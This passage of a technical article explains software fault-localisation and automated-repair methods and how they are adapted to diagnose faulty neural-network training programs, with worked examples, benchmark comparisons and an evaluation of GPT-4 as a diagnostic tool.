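# Locating and repairing faults in neural networks with methods from software engineering

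## How faults are found and repaired in programs, and what a fault is in a neural network

In software engineering, fault localisation ranks the parts of a program by how likely each is to be responsible for wrong behaviour, and automated program repair changes the program until that behaviour stops. Researchers developed both for source code, which people write and can read. Since about 2018 they have been applying these methods to neural networks, the systems behind image classifiers and language models, whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training.

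A failure is wrong behaviour by a program, such as a crash or a wrong answer. A fault is the part of the program that causes the failure. Tests reveal failures, but finding the faults that cause them is a separate task.

### One faulty function

Nguyen, Qi and colleagues (2013), in *SemFix*, work through a fragment of Tcas, a collision-avoidance program for aircraft. In shortened form, with numbers on the lines that matter, it looks like this:

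```
    def upward_preferred(inhibit, up, down):
1       if inhibit:
2           bias = down       # fault: should be up + 100
        else:
3           bias = up
4       if bias > down:
5           return 1
        else:
6           return 0
```

The function should add 100 to `up` if `inhibit` is 1, then return 1 if the result is greater than `down`. Its test suite has five tests, each consisting of an input and the correct output.

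| Test | Result | inhibit | up | down | Actual output | Right output | Numbered lines that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 2 | fail | 1 | 11 | 110 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 3 | pass | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | fail | 1 | −20 | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| 5 | pass | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1, 3, 4, 6 |

Tests 2 and 4 expose the failure, but neither gives the line number of the fault. Test 1 runs the faulty line but passes, because the wrong expression and the right one both give 100 for these inputs.

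### Two ways of finding the line

Spectrum-based localisation starts from a record of which lines run in which tests. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, Jones and Harrold (2005) give the intuition that code which runs mainly in failing tests deserves more suspicion than code which runs mainly in passing ones. A formula, such as Tarantula, turns the counts into a suspiciousness score for each line, and the method ranks the lines by score. It works well on the Tcas function. Line 2 comes first because it runs in both failing tests and only one of the three passing tests. Line 6 also runs in both failing tests, but in two passing ones, so it comes second. Lines 1 and 4 run in every test and rank in the middle, while lines 3 and 5 never run in a failing test.

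Some simpler methods rule out every line that any passing test has run. Here that would rule out every line, including the faulty one, which test 1 runs and still passes. Tarantula tolerates such passes, which Jones and Harrold count among its main advantages. However, its ranking is still based on correlation. Line 6 scores high only because it is downstream of the fault, and Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009) accept that relying on statistical coincidence inherently limits a method's accuracy.

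Mutation-based localisation changes the program instead of only observing it. It makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and reruns the tests on every copy. *Ask the Mutants*, by Moon, Kim and colleagues, presents MUSE, a method based on two conjectures: changing a faulty line is more likely than changing a correct one to make failing tests pass, and changing a correct line is more likely to make passing tests fail. Metallaxis, the other well-known method of this kind, also takes into account mutants that only change how a test fails.

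The Tcas function shows both the idea and its weakness. Replacing `down` with `down + 1` on line 2 makes tests 2 and 4 pass and test 1 fail. Replacing `up` with `-up` on line 3 fixes no failing test and makes test 3 fail. Both results fit the conjectures. But replacing `>` with `>=` on line 4, which is correct, changes the same three test results as the mutation on line 2, so these two mutants alone cannot distinguish the faulty line 2 from the correct line 4.

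Mutation helps most when every test runs the faulty line, because coverage then provides no information about it. Moon and colleagues give an example of a six-statement function in which three spectrum-based formulas tie the fault at rank five, while their mutation-based method, MUSE, ranks it first. On 14 faulty versions of five real programs, someone reading down MUSE's list would reach the fault after 7.4 statements on average. They report that this is about 25 times more precise than the best spectrum-based formula of the time.

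That advantage disappeared on real faults in a larger trial. In *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), Pearson, Campos and colleagues compared seven methods on 3,242 artificial faults and 323 real ones from the same Java programs. MUSE often did extremely well on the artificial faults because a mutation had created each one, so another mutation could often undo it exactly. Hardly any real faults can be undone that way. On the real faults, a programmer using MUSE would have had to read about 21% of the statements on average before reaching the fault, compared with about 4% using the best spectrum-based formula. None of the ten earlier claims that Pearson and colleagues rechecked was confirmed on real faults. The runs needed for the mutation-based scores took over 100,000 hours of processor time.

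### Two ways of repairing it

A generate-and-validate method produces many candidate patches, runs the tests on each and stops when one passes them all. The best-known example is GenProg, which Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) describe as a form of simulated evolution. GenProg first localises the fault crudely, giving full weight to statements that only failing tests run and a very small weight to those that passing tests also run. It leaves all other statements alone. It then makes a population of program variants by deleting, inserting or swapping statements, mostly where the weight is high. Inserted code always comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably wrote it correctly in another. GenProg keeps and recombines the variants that pass more tests. Once a variant passes every test, GenProg removes its unnecessary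 edits.

Le Goues and colleagues illustrate this with a web server that an attacker can crash by sending a negative content length. One variant prevents the crash by not processing any requests. It passes the test for the attack and is rejected only because it fails a second test, which fetches an ordinary page. The search eventually copies in a length check from another function in the server.

GenProg found a repair in 77% of trials across 16 C programs, and *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs at $8 each. Those counts treat a bug as fixed when the tests pass. But *Angelix*, by Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, cites a later re-examination which found that most of GenProg's repairs avoided the bug by deleting functionality.

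Constraint-based repair works out what a correct expression would have to do before it writes one. SemFix, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, takes the top line of a Tarantula ranking, line 2 in the example, and replaces its right-hand side with an unknown value. It runs each test normally up to that point and then follows both branches of the comparison on line 4. Test 2 comes out right only if the unknown is greater than 110, test 4 only if it is greater than 60, and test 1 only if it is at most 100. The unknown therefore has to be some function *f* of the inputs `(inhibit, up, down)` that satisfies

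*f*(1, 11, 110) > 110,  *f*(1, 0, 100) ≤ 100,  *f*(1, −20, 60) > 60.

No constant can do this, because it would have to be both above 110 and at most 100. SemFix then allows one addition, and a constraint solver returns `up + 100`, the correct repair. GenProg could not have found this repair by copying code, because the expression appears nowhere in the function. On programs with planted bugs, SemFix repaired three times as many faulty versions as a genetic search did. However, it changes only one statement, and within that statement only an assigned value or a branch condition.

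Angelix lifts the one-statement limit by putting unknowns in several suspicious expressions at once. It records which combinations of values would make each test pass, then builds a patch that stays close to the original code. Mechtaev and colleagues applied it to programs as large as Wireshark, which has 2.8 million lines, and obtained 28 repairs, compared with GenProg's 11. But they classed 21% of Angelix's repairs as deleting functionality.

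### Patches that satisfy only the tests

If the Tcas suite lacked test 4, `up + down` would satisfy every remaining constraint on line 2. With that patch and `inhibit` at 1, the function returns 1 whenever `up` is positive, however large `down` is. This is called patch overfitting, because the patch passes the tests that guided the repair but is wrong on some other inputs.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured how often patches pass the tests used to build them but fail others. They collected 998 faulty student submissions for six small C programming assignments. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by an instructor from the assignment and one generated by a tool from a reference solution. GenProg and a second repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, built patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers checked the patches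 with the generated tests. The median GenProg patch passed all the instructor's tests and 75.0% of the generated ones (mean 68.7%). For TrpAutoRepair, the median was the same and the mean was 72.1%. When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair often made it worse.

In one of their cases, a student's function for the median of three numbers failed one of the instructor's seven tests. GenProg, this time using the six generated tests, produced a patch that passed all six but failed two of the instructor's seven.

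The programs in this study are 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large software. The tools did not do significantly worse than the students, whose fixes also overfitted. More tests help, but the choice of tests also matters, since patches generalised much better when the instructor's suite guided the repair than when the generated suite did. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair (2017)* reports a similar result for real software. On 224 bugs in Java programs, extra generated tests often changed the patch without making incorrect patches correct.

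### What a neural network is

A neural network is also a function from inputs to outputs, but it consists of a great many copies of one simple operation. The unit that performs the operation is a neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and bias *b*, the neuron's output, or activation, is

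*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 turns the inputs (3, 1) into 5.5 and the inputs (1, 3) into 0.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A classifier for handwritten digits might take the brightness of 784 pixels, feed it to a layer of 100 neurons, and end in a layer that produces ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the classifier's answer. The 100-neuron layer alone has 78,400 weights. A language model works the same way but has billions of weights, and its scores rank the possible next fragments of text.

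Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them on examples with known answers. The adjustment needs a measure of error, the loss. For a classifier this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a short step the other way:

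new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry.

Then it takes the next batch and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The learning rate sets the length of each step. The loss jumps about or grows if the rate is too large, and training makes very little progress if it is too small.

When the repair methods above are applied to a neural network, an input serves as a test, a wrong label from the network as a failing test, and a change to the weights as a patch. The analogy is imperfect because every input to an ordinary network passes through every layer, so knowing which parts ran does not distinguish failing tests from passing ones. A spectrum-based method has to measure something else, such as how strongly each neuron responded.

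### Three places where a fault may be

If a digit classifier keeps classifying sevens as ones, the cause may be in the training program. This program consists of the source code and settings that produced the network, including its architecture, loss function and learning rate. A programmer can read and edit it like any other code. But its faults are unlike the one in Tcas, because a training program with a badly chosen learning rate can finish without an error message and still produce a poor network.

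The training data may also be at fault. If a tenth of the sevens are labeled "1", or if all of them come from writers who put a bar through the stem, a flawless training program will still produce a network that misreads sevens. The fix is to correct or extend the data and train again.

The third candidate is the trained weights. Repair methods of this kind start with the finished network, pick out some neurons or weights as responsible for the fault, and change the weights directly. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation and alters every weight, so it may remove old errors but introduce new ones. A direct edit takes little computation and leaves most of the network unchanged.

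It is less clear what "fault" means for a weight. Line 2 of the Tcas function is wrong because it departs from what the function should compute, and a reader who knows the specification can see this. There is no correct value to compare a weight of 0.37 with, because two training runs from different random starts can give equally good classifiers with entirely different weights. In practice, calling a weight faulty means predicting that some change to it would remove the failure without doing harm elsewhere. The same error can also be blamed on the data, the loss function and the weights at once: the mislabelled sevens caused it, a better loss function might have limited their effect, and altering a few weights may hide it.

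### Five assumptions

Anyone who applies these methods to neural networks inherits at least five assumptions, none of which holds perfectly even for programs.

1. The parts are separate and readable. A line of code has a place of its own and a meaning that a programmer can check. Yet lines that always run together receive the same score from any spectrum-based method, as Moon and colleagues point out, so the ranking cannot tell them apart. Nor are lines independent. Mechtaev and colleagues stress that an edit in one place changes the execution that the next edit has to deal with.

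2. Each test has a clear pass or fail. That requires somebody to know the right output. Smith and colleagues could generate tests because they had a reference solution, which most projects lack. Some failures also depend on timing or chance, so the same test can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, and Le Goues and colleagues concede that nobody can always localise such bugs.

3. The fault has one place, and the accepted fix reveals it. Researchers mark a localisation method against a ground truth, usually the lines that a known fix changed. In the collection of real Java bugs that Pearson and colleagues used, 76% of fixes span several statements, and in 30% of cases the fix adds code, so that the faulty program contains no wrong line to find. For one bug in Google's Closure compiler the missing check could have gone in any of three places, and the programmer happened to pick one. Pearson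 and colleagues had to work out the acceptable places by hand for every fault of omission.

4. The place that causes the failure is the place to patch. In the Tcas function the cause is line 2, but a programmer could leave that line alone and make line 4 compare `up + 100 * inhibit` with `down`. The result would be ugly and entirely correct. Better localisation does not reliably mean faster repair either. Moon and colleagues recount an experiment in which GenProg got by with fewer candidate patches when it used a formula that ranks the faulty line lower, because the formula with the better ranking gave almost equally high scores to some correct lines.

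5. A small patch leaves other behaviour alone. This sounds like common sense, and GenProg's designers trimmed their patches partly for that reason. When Smith and colleagues compared trimmed with untrimmed patches, they found no detectable difference in how many held-out tests each passed. TrpAutoRepair never makes more than a single edit, and it still broke behaviour that had been correct.

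## Finding faults in the program that trains a network: DeepFD and its rivals

A training program is ordinary source code, but the spectrum-based methods that work on functions like the one in Tcas are poorly suited to it. They need some lines to run in failing tests but not in passing ones, and nearly every line of a training program runs every time. Also, the only test that matters is whether the finished network is accurate enough. Tools for finding faults in training programs therefore look for other evidence, either in the numbers that training produces or in the ways the code departs from accepted practice. They name a setting, such as the learning rate, and sometimes the layer it belongs to, instead of ranking lines.

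An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the number of epochs sets how long training lasts. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the simplest is the subtraction given earlier. The activation function is the fixed function at the end of each neuron, such as ReLU. Softmax, common in the last layer of a classifier, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The initialisation is the rule for choosing the starting weights.

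### Watching a training run

DeepLocalize (2021) attaches a callback, a small piece of code, to the training loop (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, 2024). The callback records the loss, accuracy, weights, gradients and activations, and DeepLocalize compares them with a list of known symptoms. Its report gives the iteration at which it stopped the run, the layer where the problem arose, and whether it arose in the forward pass, when the layers compute their outputs, or in the backward pass, when training computes the gradients. Its messages, such as an error before or after an activation, show where a value went wrong but not which setting to change.

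DeepDiagnosis (2022) extends the list of symptoms and links them to advice. One symptom is the vanishing gradient, in which a layer's gradient entries shrink almost to zero, so its weights barely change. The sigmoid, an older activation function that squeezes every sum into the range 0 to 1, often causes this because its curve is nearly flat for large inputs. When DeepDiagnosis finds a vanishing gradient, it stops the run and recommends replacing the sigmoid or changing the number of layers.

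AutoTrainer (2021) also carries out repairs. It takes a trained network that performs badly, continues the training, and monitors it for five symptoms: vanishing gradients, exploding gradients, an oscillating loss, slow convergence, and "dying ReLU", where neurons output zero for every input and stop learning. Each symptom has an ordered list of remedies, such as another activation function or an adjusted learning rate. AutoTrainer applies the first remedy, trains for one more epoch, and tries the next if the symptom persists. Because it never restarts from random weights, it repairs the existing network but does not show whether the training program would now produce a good one from scratch.

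### Checking the code against rules

UMLAUT (2021) also uses a callback, but combines it with checks on the code. Its ten heuristics come from library documentation, textbooks, lecture notes and blogs. Some check the data and the run, for instance whether the inputs are on a sensible scale, or whether accuracy on held-out data passes 95% after the third epoch, which is suspiciously good. Others check the choice of activation functions. Its designers tested it with 15 people and six planted bugs, mainly to see whether developers found it useful.

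NeuraLint (2021) checks the program without running it. It converts the code into a graph of layers and their properties and applies 23 rules to it. One rule, which has a mathematical basis, forbids giving all weights the same starting value. Neurons that start out identical compute the same output, receive the same gradient and stay identical, so a layer of 100 neurons is no more useful than a layer of one. Other rules are closer to stylistic conventions, such as the rule that fully connected layers should have fewer neurons the nearer they are to the output.

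### Learning from broken copies

DeepFD (2022) replaces the hand-written rules with classifiers. Its designers took correct training programs and injected up to five faults into each: a different loss function, optimiser, activation function or learning rate, or fewer epochs. They ran the original and faulty programs and recorded the same kind of run-time data that DeepLocalize uses. From each run's data they computed 160 features, such as the variance and skewness of a series of values. They then trained three standard classifiers (nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a random forest) to predict a program's faults from these features.

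DeepFD trains a new program 20 times to even out the effect of chance, then reports every fault that at least one of the three classifiers predicts. It can report only the five kinds of fault that its designers injected. It does not identify which layer is faulty or whether a learning rate is too high or too low.

DeepFD learns from mutants of other programs, whereas MUSE mutates the faulty program itself. DeepFD therefore relies on the assumption that the same fault leaves similar traces in every program.

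DEFault follows the same plan on a larger scale. Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained it on 14,652 programs, of which 9,855 were faulty, and covered seven groups of faults, including wrong layers. One classifier detects whether a program is faulty, and others then classify the fault by group. For faults in the structure of the network, DEFault also analyses the code, and a method called SHAP calculates how much each property of the code contributed to the diagnosis.

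The DEFault paper's motivating example is a program from the question site StackOverflow that should sort pictures of car crashes into minor, moderate and severe. Its accuracy is about 32%, no better than guessing. The accepted answer lists three faults: the wrong number of neurons in the last layer, a sigmoid where softmax belongs, and an unsuitable loss function. AutoTrainer and DeepLocalize found nothing. UMLAUT wrongly reported missing activation functions. DeepFD has no category for the layer fault and missed the loss function fault. DEFault found all three, though its designers chose the example.

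On 52 real programs, DEFault detected about 94% of the faulty ones and diagnosed the cause in about 63%. Jahan and colleagues report that this diagnosis rate is 11.54% above DeepFD's, which corresponds to six of the 52 programs.

### Which faults are real

Those 52 programs come from the benchmark that DeepFD's designers had assembled, which holds 58 faulty programs from StackOverflow and the code-hosting site GitHub, each with a repaired version. In a 2023 study, *Repairing DNN Architecture: Are We There Yet?*, Jinhan Kim and several of the researchers who later tested the localisation tools checked all 58. They looked at whether the model, the data and the fix matched the original post, whether the faulty version performed badly when run, and whether the repaired version performed better. Only nine of the 58 programs passed all three checks.

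Jahan and colleagues had more success with their own collection, reproducing 60 of 89 programs from StackOverflow. They were also more permissive, fixing crashes, substituting dummy data where they had to, and modifying a program further when the suggested fix did not fully work. This is reasonable for making training material, but the resulting labels are weak evidence of what was originally wrong with the programs.

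DeepFD's designers reported that it found 42% of the faults in their 58 programs, compared with UMLAUT's 23%. If 49 of those programs do not reliably show the faults they are labelled with, it is unclear what the 42% measures. DEFault's figures have the same weakness.

### A test on 22 faults

Humbatova and colleagues used the nine reproducible faults and added 13 artificial ones, which the mutation tool DeepCrime had injected into working programs for recognising handwritten digits, classifying small colour images and sorting news stories. Each artificial fault has one wrong setting, whereas the real ones have up to five. They tested DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis, UMLAUT and NeuraLint. They left out DeepLocalize because its messages do not correspond to particular settings, and AutoTrainer because it patches trained networks. They ran DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT 20 times on each program and took the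 most frequent answer. DeepFD already trains each program 20 times, and NeuraLint needs no training.

They marked each answer by recall, the share of the true faults that the tool named, and by precision, the share of the named faults that were true:

recall = correctly named faults / true faults,  precision = correctly named faults / all named faults.

For example, according to the known fix, the program in D6, one of the real faults, has four faults: the learning rate, the number of epochs, the loss function and an activation function. DeepFD named the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of epochs. The last two are correct, so recall is 2/4 = 0.5 and precision is 2/3 = 0.67. The other three tools found nothing in this program.

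Averaged over all 22 faults, DeepFD had the best recall, 0.31, and NeuraLint had the best precision, 0.23. DeepFD led because of the real faults, where its recall was 0.30 and no other tool exceeded 0.08. But these faults came from DeepFD's own benchmark, and its designers had chosen the five categories based on which faults were common there. In two cases, DeepFD also received credit for naming the activation function without having to identify the layer. Without those two cases, its recall falls to 0.21, about the same as NeuraLint's and UMLAUT's.

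DeepFD scored slightly below what random guessing would be expected to achieve. It has only five possible answers and usually gives about three of them. Based on the published answers, a guesser who named as many faults as DeepFD did for each program, but picked them at random, would have an expected recall of about 0.37 and an expected precision of about 0.25, compared with DeepFD's 0.31 and 0.19. With 22 programs the difference means little, but these answers give no evidence that the 160 features and 20 training runs did better than guessing.

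DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT fail in a different way, by often giving no usable answer. DeepDiagnosis had none for 15 of the 22 programs and UMLAUT had none for 14. An empty answer counts as zero, which lowers their averages. When they did name a fault, DeepDiagnosis was right for four programs out of seven and UMLAUT for five out of eight. However, Humbatova and colleagues had removed a common false alarm before counting, so the tools' fault reports are less trustworthy than these figures suggest. UMLAUT advised a softmax in the last layer for 20 of the 22 programs, and in 73% of those cases the layer already had one. DeepDiagnosis gave the same advice 15 times and was wrong in two thirds of them. A programmer using either tool would have had to recognise and ignore these messages.

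### Searching for other fixes

All these scores depend on one known fix per program, and a StackOverflow answer is just one person's suggestion. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for other fixes that work just as well. They called this neutrality analysis, after the observation that many random changes to a program leave its behaviour on the tests unchanged.

1. Train the faulty program ten times, take its average accuracy on the test data, and put it in a queue.
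2. Take the first program from the queue and make all its neighbours, which are copies with one setting changed. A change may multiply or divide the learning rate by ten, double or halve the epochs or the neurons in a layer, delete or duplicate a layer, or choose another loss function, optimiser, activation function, initialisation or batch size.
3. Train every neighbour ten times. If its average is at least as good as that of the program it came from, keep it as a candidate. If it is also at least as good as the known fix, record it as an alternative fix.
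4. Put the five best candidates in the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty or 48 hours have passed.

An alternative fix may combine several changes, because a candidate can have neighbours of its own. For programs evaluated by prediction error rather than accuracy, the search uses the error.

The search found an average of 69 alternative fixes per injected fault and 28 per real one, but the counts varied widely. The three faults in the digit classifier, which is small and trains quickly, account for 701 of the 899 alternatives for injected faults, and the other ten average about 20 each. The search found no alternatives for four of the 22 faults in the time allowed.

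Humbatova and colleagues then rescored the tools, using the fix that best matched each tool's answer for recall and averaging over the fixes for precision. DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61 and its precision to 0.41, although the precision figures for the individual faults average only 0.37. Its recall on D6 rose from 0.5 to 1, so at least one alternative fix consists entirely of settings that DeepFD had named.

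| Tool | Recall, injected faults | Recall, real faults | Recall, all | Precision, all | Recall with alternative fixes | Precision with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| NeuraLint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

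### Does the fault have a place?

The third of the five assumptions was that a fault has a single location, which the accepted fix reveals. The bug in the Closure compiler was an exception, and such exceptions seem to be normal in training programs.

DeepCrime had given one of the news classifiers a wrong activation function, which both UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis identified. NeuraLint identified the loss function instead. This counted as a mistake until the search found that changing only the loss function works as well as the known fix. That is probably because a loss function is designed for outputs in a certain form and the activation function determines that form, so changing either function can fix a mismatch. Unlike the fault in line 2 of the Tcas function, this one has no single location.

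But if alternative fixes also count as correct, the score no longer measures whether a tool found the cause of a fault. The cause is known for these 13 programs, because DeepCrime changed one setting and the program got worse. A tool that names a different setting has not found the cause, even if its suggestion works. A programmer may care more about whether the suggestion works, but the natural way to test that is to apply it and retrain. DeepFD alone cannot be tested this way, because it does not give the new value.

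Another objection is that almost any answer will match some fix if the search for fixes is wide enough. Each answer is scored against the fix it matches best, so recall can only rise as the list of fixes grows, and it rises most easily for a tool that names many settings. The blind guesser would also score higher under this marking, so DeepFD's 0.61 cannot be compared with the guesser's earlier 0.37.

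The alternative fixes may also include unnecessary changes. GenProg removes such changes from its patches, but nobody did this for the alternative fixes, so a change that made no difference still counts as part of the fix. In one digit classifier, the injected fault was the initialisation. DeepDiagnosis reported the learning rate and received a recall of 0.5 under the new marking, so some accepted fix changes the learning rate and one other setting. If that other setting was the initialisation, DeepDiagnosis may have received credit for a change that wasn't needed.

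The standard for a fix is sometimes low, too. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025), which extends the study, reports the accuracy of each program before and after its known fix. For fault D8, the fix raises accuracy only from 28% to 35%, and all 73 programs that the search kept did at least as well. The paper also leaves some doubt about where the search begins. The algorithm starts from the faulty program, but the caption of an example describes a search that starts from the known fix. Starting there would make harmless variations of that fix easier to find.

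The search did not credit everything, however. Recall improved on nine faults for DeepFD and on six for NeuraLint, but on only two each for UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis, and the order of the tools by recall stayed the same. Each alternative also matched the known fix over ten training runs. The finding that many different changes can fix the same program therefore survives the objection, but the higher scores are weak evidence of how good the tools are unless someone scores a guesser in the same way.

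### Asking a language model

Kim and colleagues also gave the 22 programs to GPT-4. The prompt contained the code, the task and, for well-known data, the name of the dataset, with a hint that the design or the settings might be wrong. They ran the prompt ten times per program, and one of the researchers matched the replies to fault types by hand. Scored against the single known fix for each program, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.39. When alternative fixes were also accepted, these rose to 0.91 and 0.46. GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program, compared with more than four and a half minutes for DeepFD.

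GPT-4 named all 13 injected faults in each of ten attempts. Guessing cannot explain this, because it named on average between one and five fault types for each of these programs, out of a much longer list. Memory might explain part of it, since the real faults come from public StackOverflow posts that may have been in GPT-4's training data. Kim and colleagues point out that the injected faults cannot have been there, which is true of the faulty copies. However, many tutorials use the same datasets as these programs, and a model that has seen many such programs can recognise the one setting that looks out of place.

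On the real faults its recall was lower, at 0.62, and varied widely. For D7, where the only fault is the learning rate, recall was 0.10, and one of the ten replies became a loop of 191 suggestions before hitting the length limit. On D6 recall was 0.35, below DeepFD's 0.5. A learning rate that suits one program may ruin another, so reading the code may not be enough to see that the rate is wrong.

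For repair, Kim and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4, all since superseded, with AutoTrainer and with methods for hyperparameter search. These methods come from machine learning and were designed to choose good settings in the first place. Random search tries random combinations and keeps the best. HEBO and BOHB use the results so far to build a statistical model of how the settings affect accuracy, and try next whatever looks promising under that model. On 30 faults, including eight in a program that estimates where an eye is looking, the researchers measured how much of the known fix's improvement each patch achieved:

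improvement rate = (patched − faulty) / (known fix − faulty).

The rate is the share of the known fix's accuracy gain that a patch achieves. If a faulty program has 67% accuracy, the known fix gives 82% and a patch gives 73%, the rate is 6/15 = 0.4. When the search methods were allowed 20 times the program's own training time, the median rates were 0.55 for both random search and HEBO, 0.45 for BOHB and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. Both GPT-4 versions reached 1.0 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.95.

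Random search thus did about as well as the elaborate methods, and much better than the one tool software engineers had built for the purpose. Kim's 2023 study had already found random search hard to beat. The designers of HEBO and BOHB had reported clear advantages over it, but on problems with six settings, whereas these programs have 15 on average. On the image classifier, which has 27, none of the three search methods improved any of the faulty programs. Where the methods succeeded, their patches changed 80% to 90% of all settings, far more than the known fixes do.

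The GPT results look at first like a triumph of diagnosis, but a closer look at the numbers suggests something else. The seven faulty news classifiers had accuracies between 28% and 67%, and GPT-4's patches brought every one of them to 81%. All three digit classifiers ended at 99%, and all eight versions of the eye program ended with the same error. This is what one would expect if GPT-4 wrote the settings it considers normal for such a task, whatever the fault was. Kim and colleagues had tried pointing out the faulty settings in the prompt, and it made hardly any difference. (They also calculate that GPT patches seldom changed the injected setting itself, with a mean overlap of only 0.18, which is hard to reconcile with one standard configuration replacing whatever was there.)

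So this kind of repair may not need localisation. Replacing every doubtful setting with a conventional one works well where a convention exists, and the programs in this test are mostly conventional. On D7, GPT-4's patches left an average error of 4.16, compared with 0.91 for random search and 0.13 for the known fix. On D9, every method stayed near 10% accuracy, while the known fix reaches 99%. One of D9's faults is in the data preparation, which the methods could not change.

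### Tensor shapes, where the fault leaves a trail

A training program can also contain faults that behave much more like the one in Tcas. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is its size in each direction. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has the shape (3, 224, 224). Each layer accepts only certain shapes, and the program crashes if a layer receives the wrong one. The studies above leave out such crashes. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with these crashes, in programs written by small open-weight language models from 2025 and 2026.

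In one of their examples a layer expects 25,088 numbers and receives 401,408. The error message points to the line that passes the data to the layer:

```
x = self.fc1(x)
```

Nothing is wrong with that line. The number 25,088 comes from earlier in the program, where the code creates the layer and sets its size to 512 × 7 × 7.

DeepGroundRepair runs the program with a tracer that records the shape of every tensor until the crash. It follows the data backwards from the line in the error message to the layer whose configuration does not fit, then finds the line that creates that layer. It blanks out the suspicious values and has a language model fill them in, with the recorded shapes written next to the code. Where two branches of a network must produce the same shape before they merge, a small constraint solver checks each proposal. This use of blanks and a solver resembles how SemFix solves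 for an unknown.

Ma and colleagues labelled the cause of 120 failures by hand. In 94.2% of them, the line in the error message was not the cause. Tracing back found the right layer in 82.5%, a far better result than any of the four older tools achieved on wrong settings. Much of the difference comes from the kind of fault. One run is enough to show whether a shape fits, and the arithmetic linking one layer's shape to the next is exact. With a learning rate, the researchers needed ten training runs to decide whether a change had helped.

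Even here, where the fault lies depends partly on which repair one chooses. The layer receives 401,408 numbers (512 × 28 × 28) but was built for 25,088 (512 × 7 × 7). One repair is to set the layer's input size to 401,408, which gives it 16 times as many weights. Another is to shrink the data from 28 by 28 to 7 by 7 before it reaches the layer, which may be what the code was meant to do. Either repair stops the crash, so the crash alone is not enough to tell which is right.

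Finding the layer did not guarantee a repair either. With the recorded shapes, DeepGroundRepair fixed 50 of the shape errors in programs for PyTorch, a widely used library, compared with 15 when the language model did not have them. But it did not completely fix any of the PyTorch programs in which two branches had mismatched shapes, partly because fixing the first mismatch often exposed another. Across all six language models, 41.2% of the finished PyTorch programs ran without crashing, compared with 31.3% for the best alternative method. Ma and colleagues did not train those programs, so the results don't show whether they would learn anything. They checked that a repair had preserved the intended network by comparing the number of lines of code before and after, which would not detect a layer with the wrong size.

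## Changing a trained network to find its faulty layer: deepmufl

When a network trains normally but gives poor answers, there is no crash to trace to its cause, as there is when a program fails on a wrong tensor shape. One can still change the network's parts one at a time and see which answers change. MUSE and Metallaxis do this for programs, and a tool called deepmufl applies both methods to the layers of a trained network.

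### How mutants turn into scores

Both methods first score each mutant and then the line that it changes. For a mutant *m*, let *f* and *p* be the numbers of originally failing and originally passing tests that it affects. *F* and *P* are the total numbers of originally failing and originally passing tests.

Metallaxis can use either of two formulas, SBI or Ochiai:

SBI score of *m* = *f* / (*f* + *p*),  Ochiai score of *m* = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*)).

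Each line gets the highest score among its mutants. The reasoning is that a fault is a small change to a correct program, so mutants in the same place should change the results of the same tests.

MUSE looks for mutants that partly undo the fault:

MUSE score of *m* = *f*/*F* − α × *p*/*P*.

A line's score is the average of its mutants' scores. The factor α balances the two terms, since mutants tend to break more tests than they fix. This factor is the share of failing tests that at least one mutant fixes, divided by the share of passing tests that at least one mutant breaks.

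Unlike MUSE, Metallaxis also counts a failing test that still fails but with a different output, as *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) explains. In the Tcas function this makes no difference, because the only possible outputs are 0 and 1. Here are the three mutants from the earlier discussion of that function and two new ones:

| Mutant | Tests fixed | Tests broken | Ochiai | MUSE |
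|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 2: `down + 1` | 2, 4 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Line 2: `down - 1` | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Line 3: `-up` | none | 3 | 0 | −0.33 |
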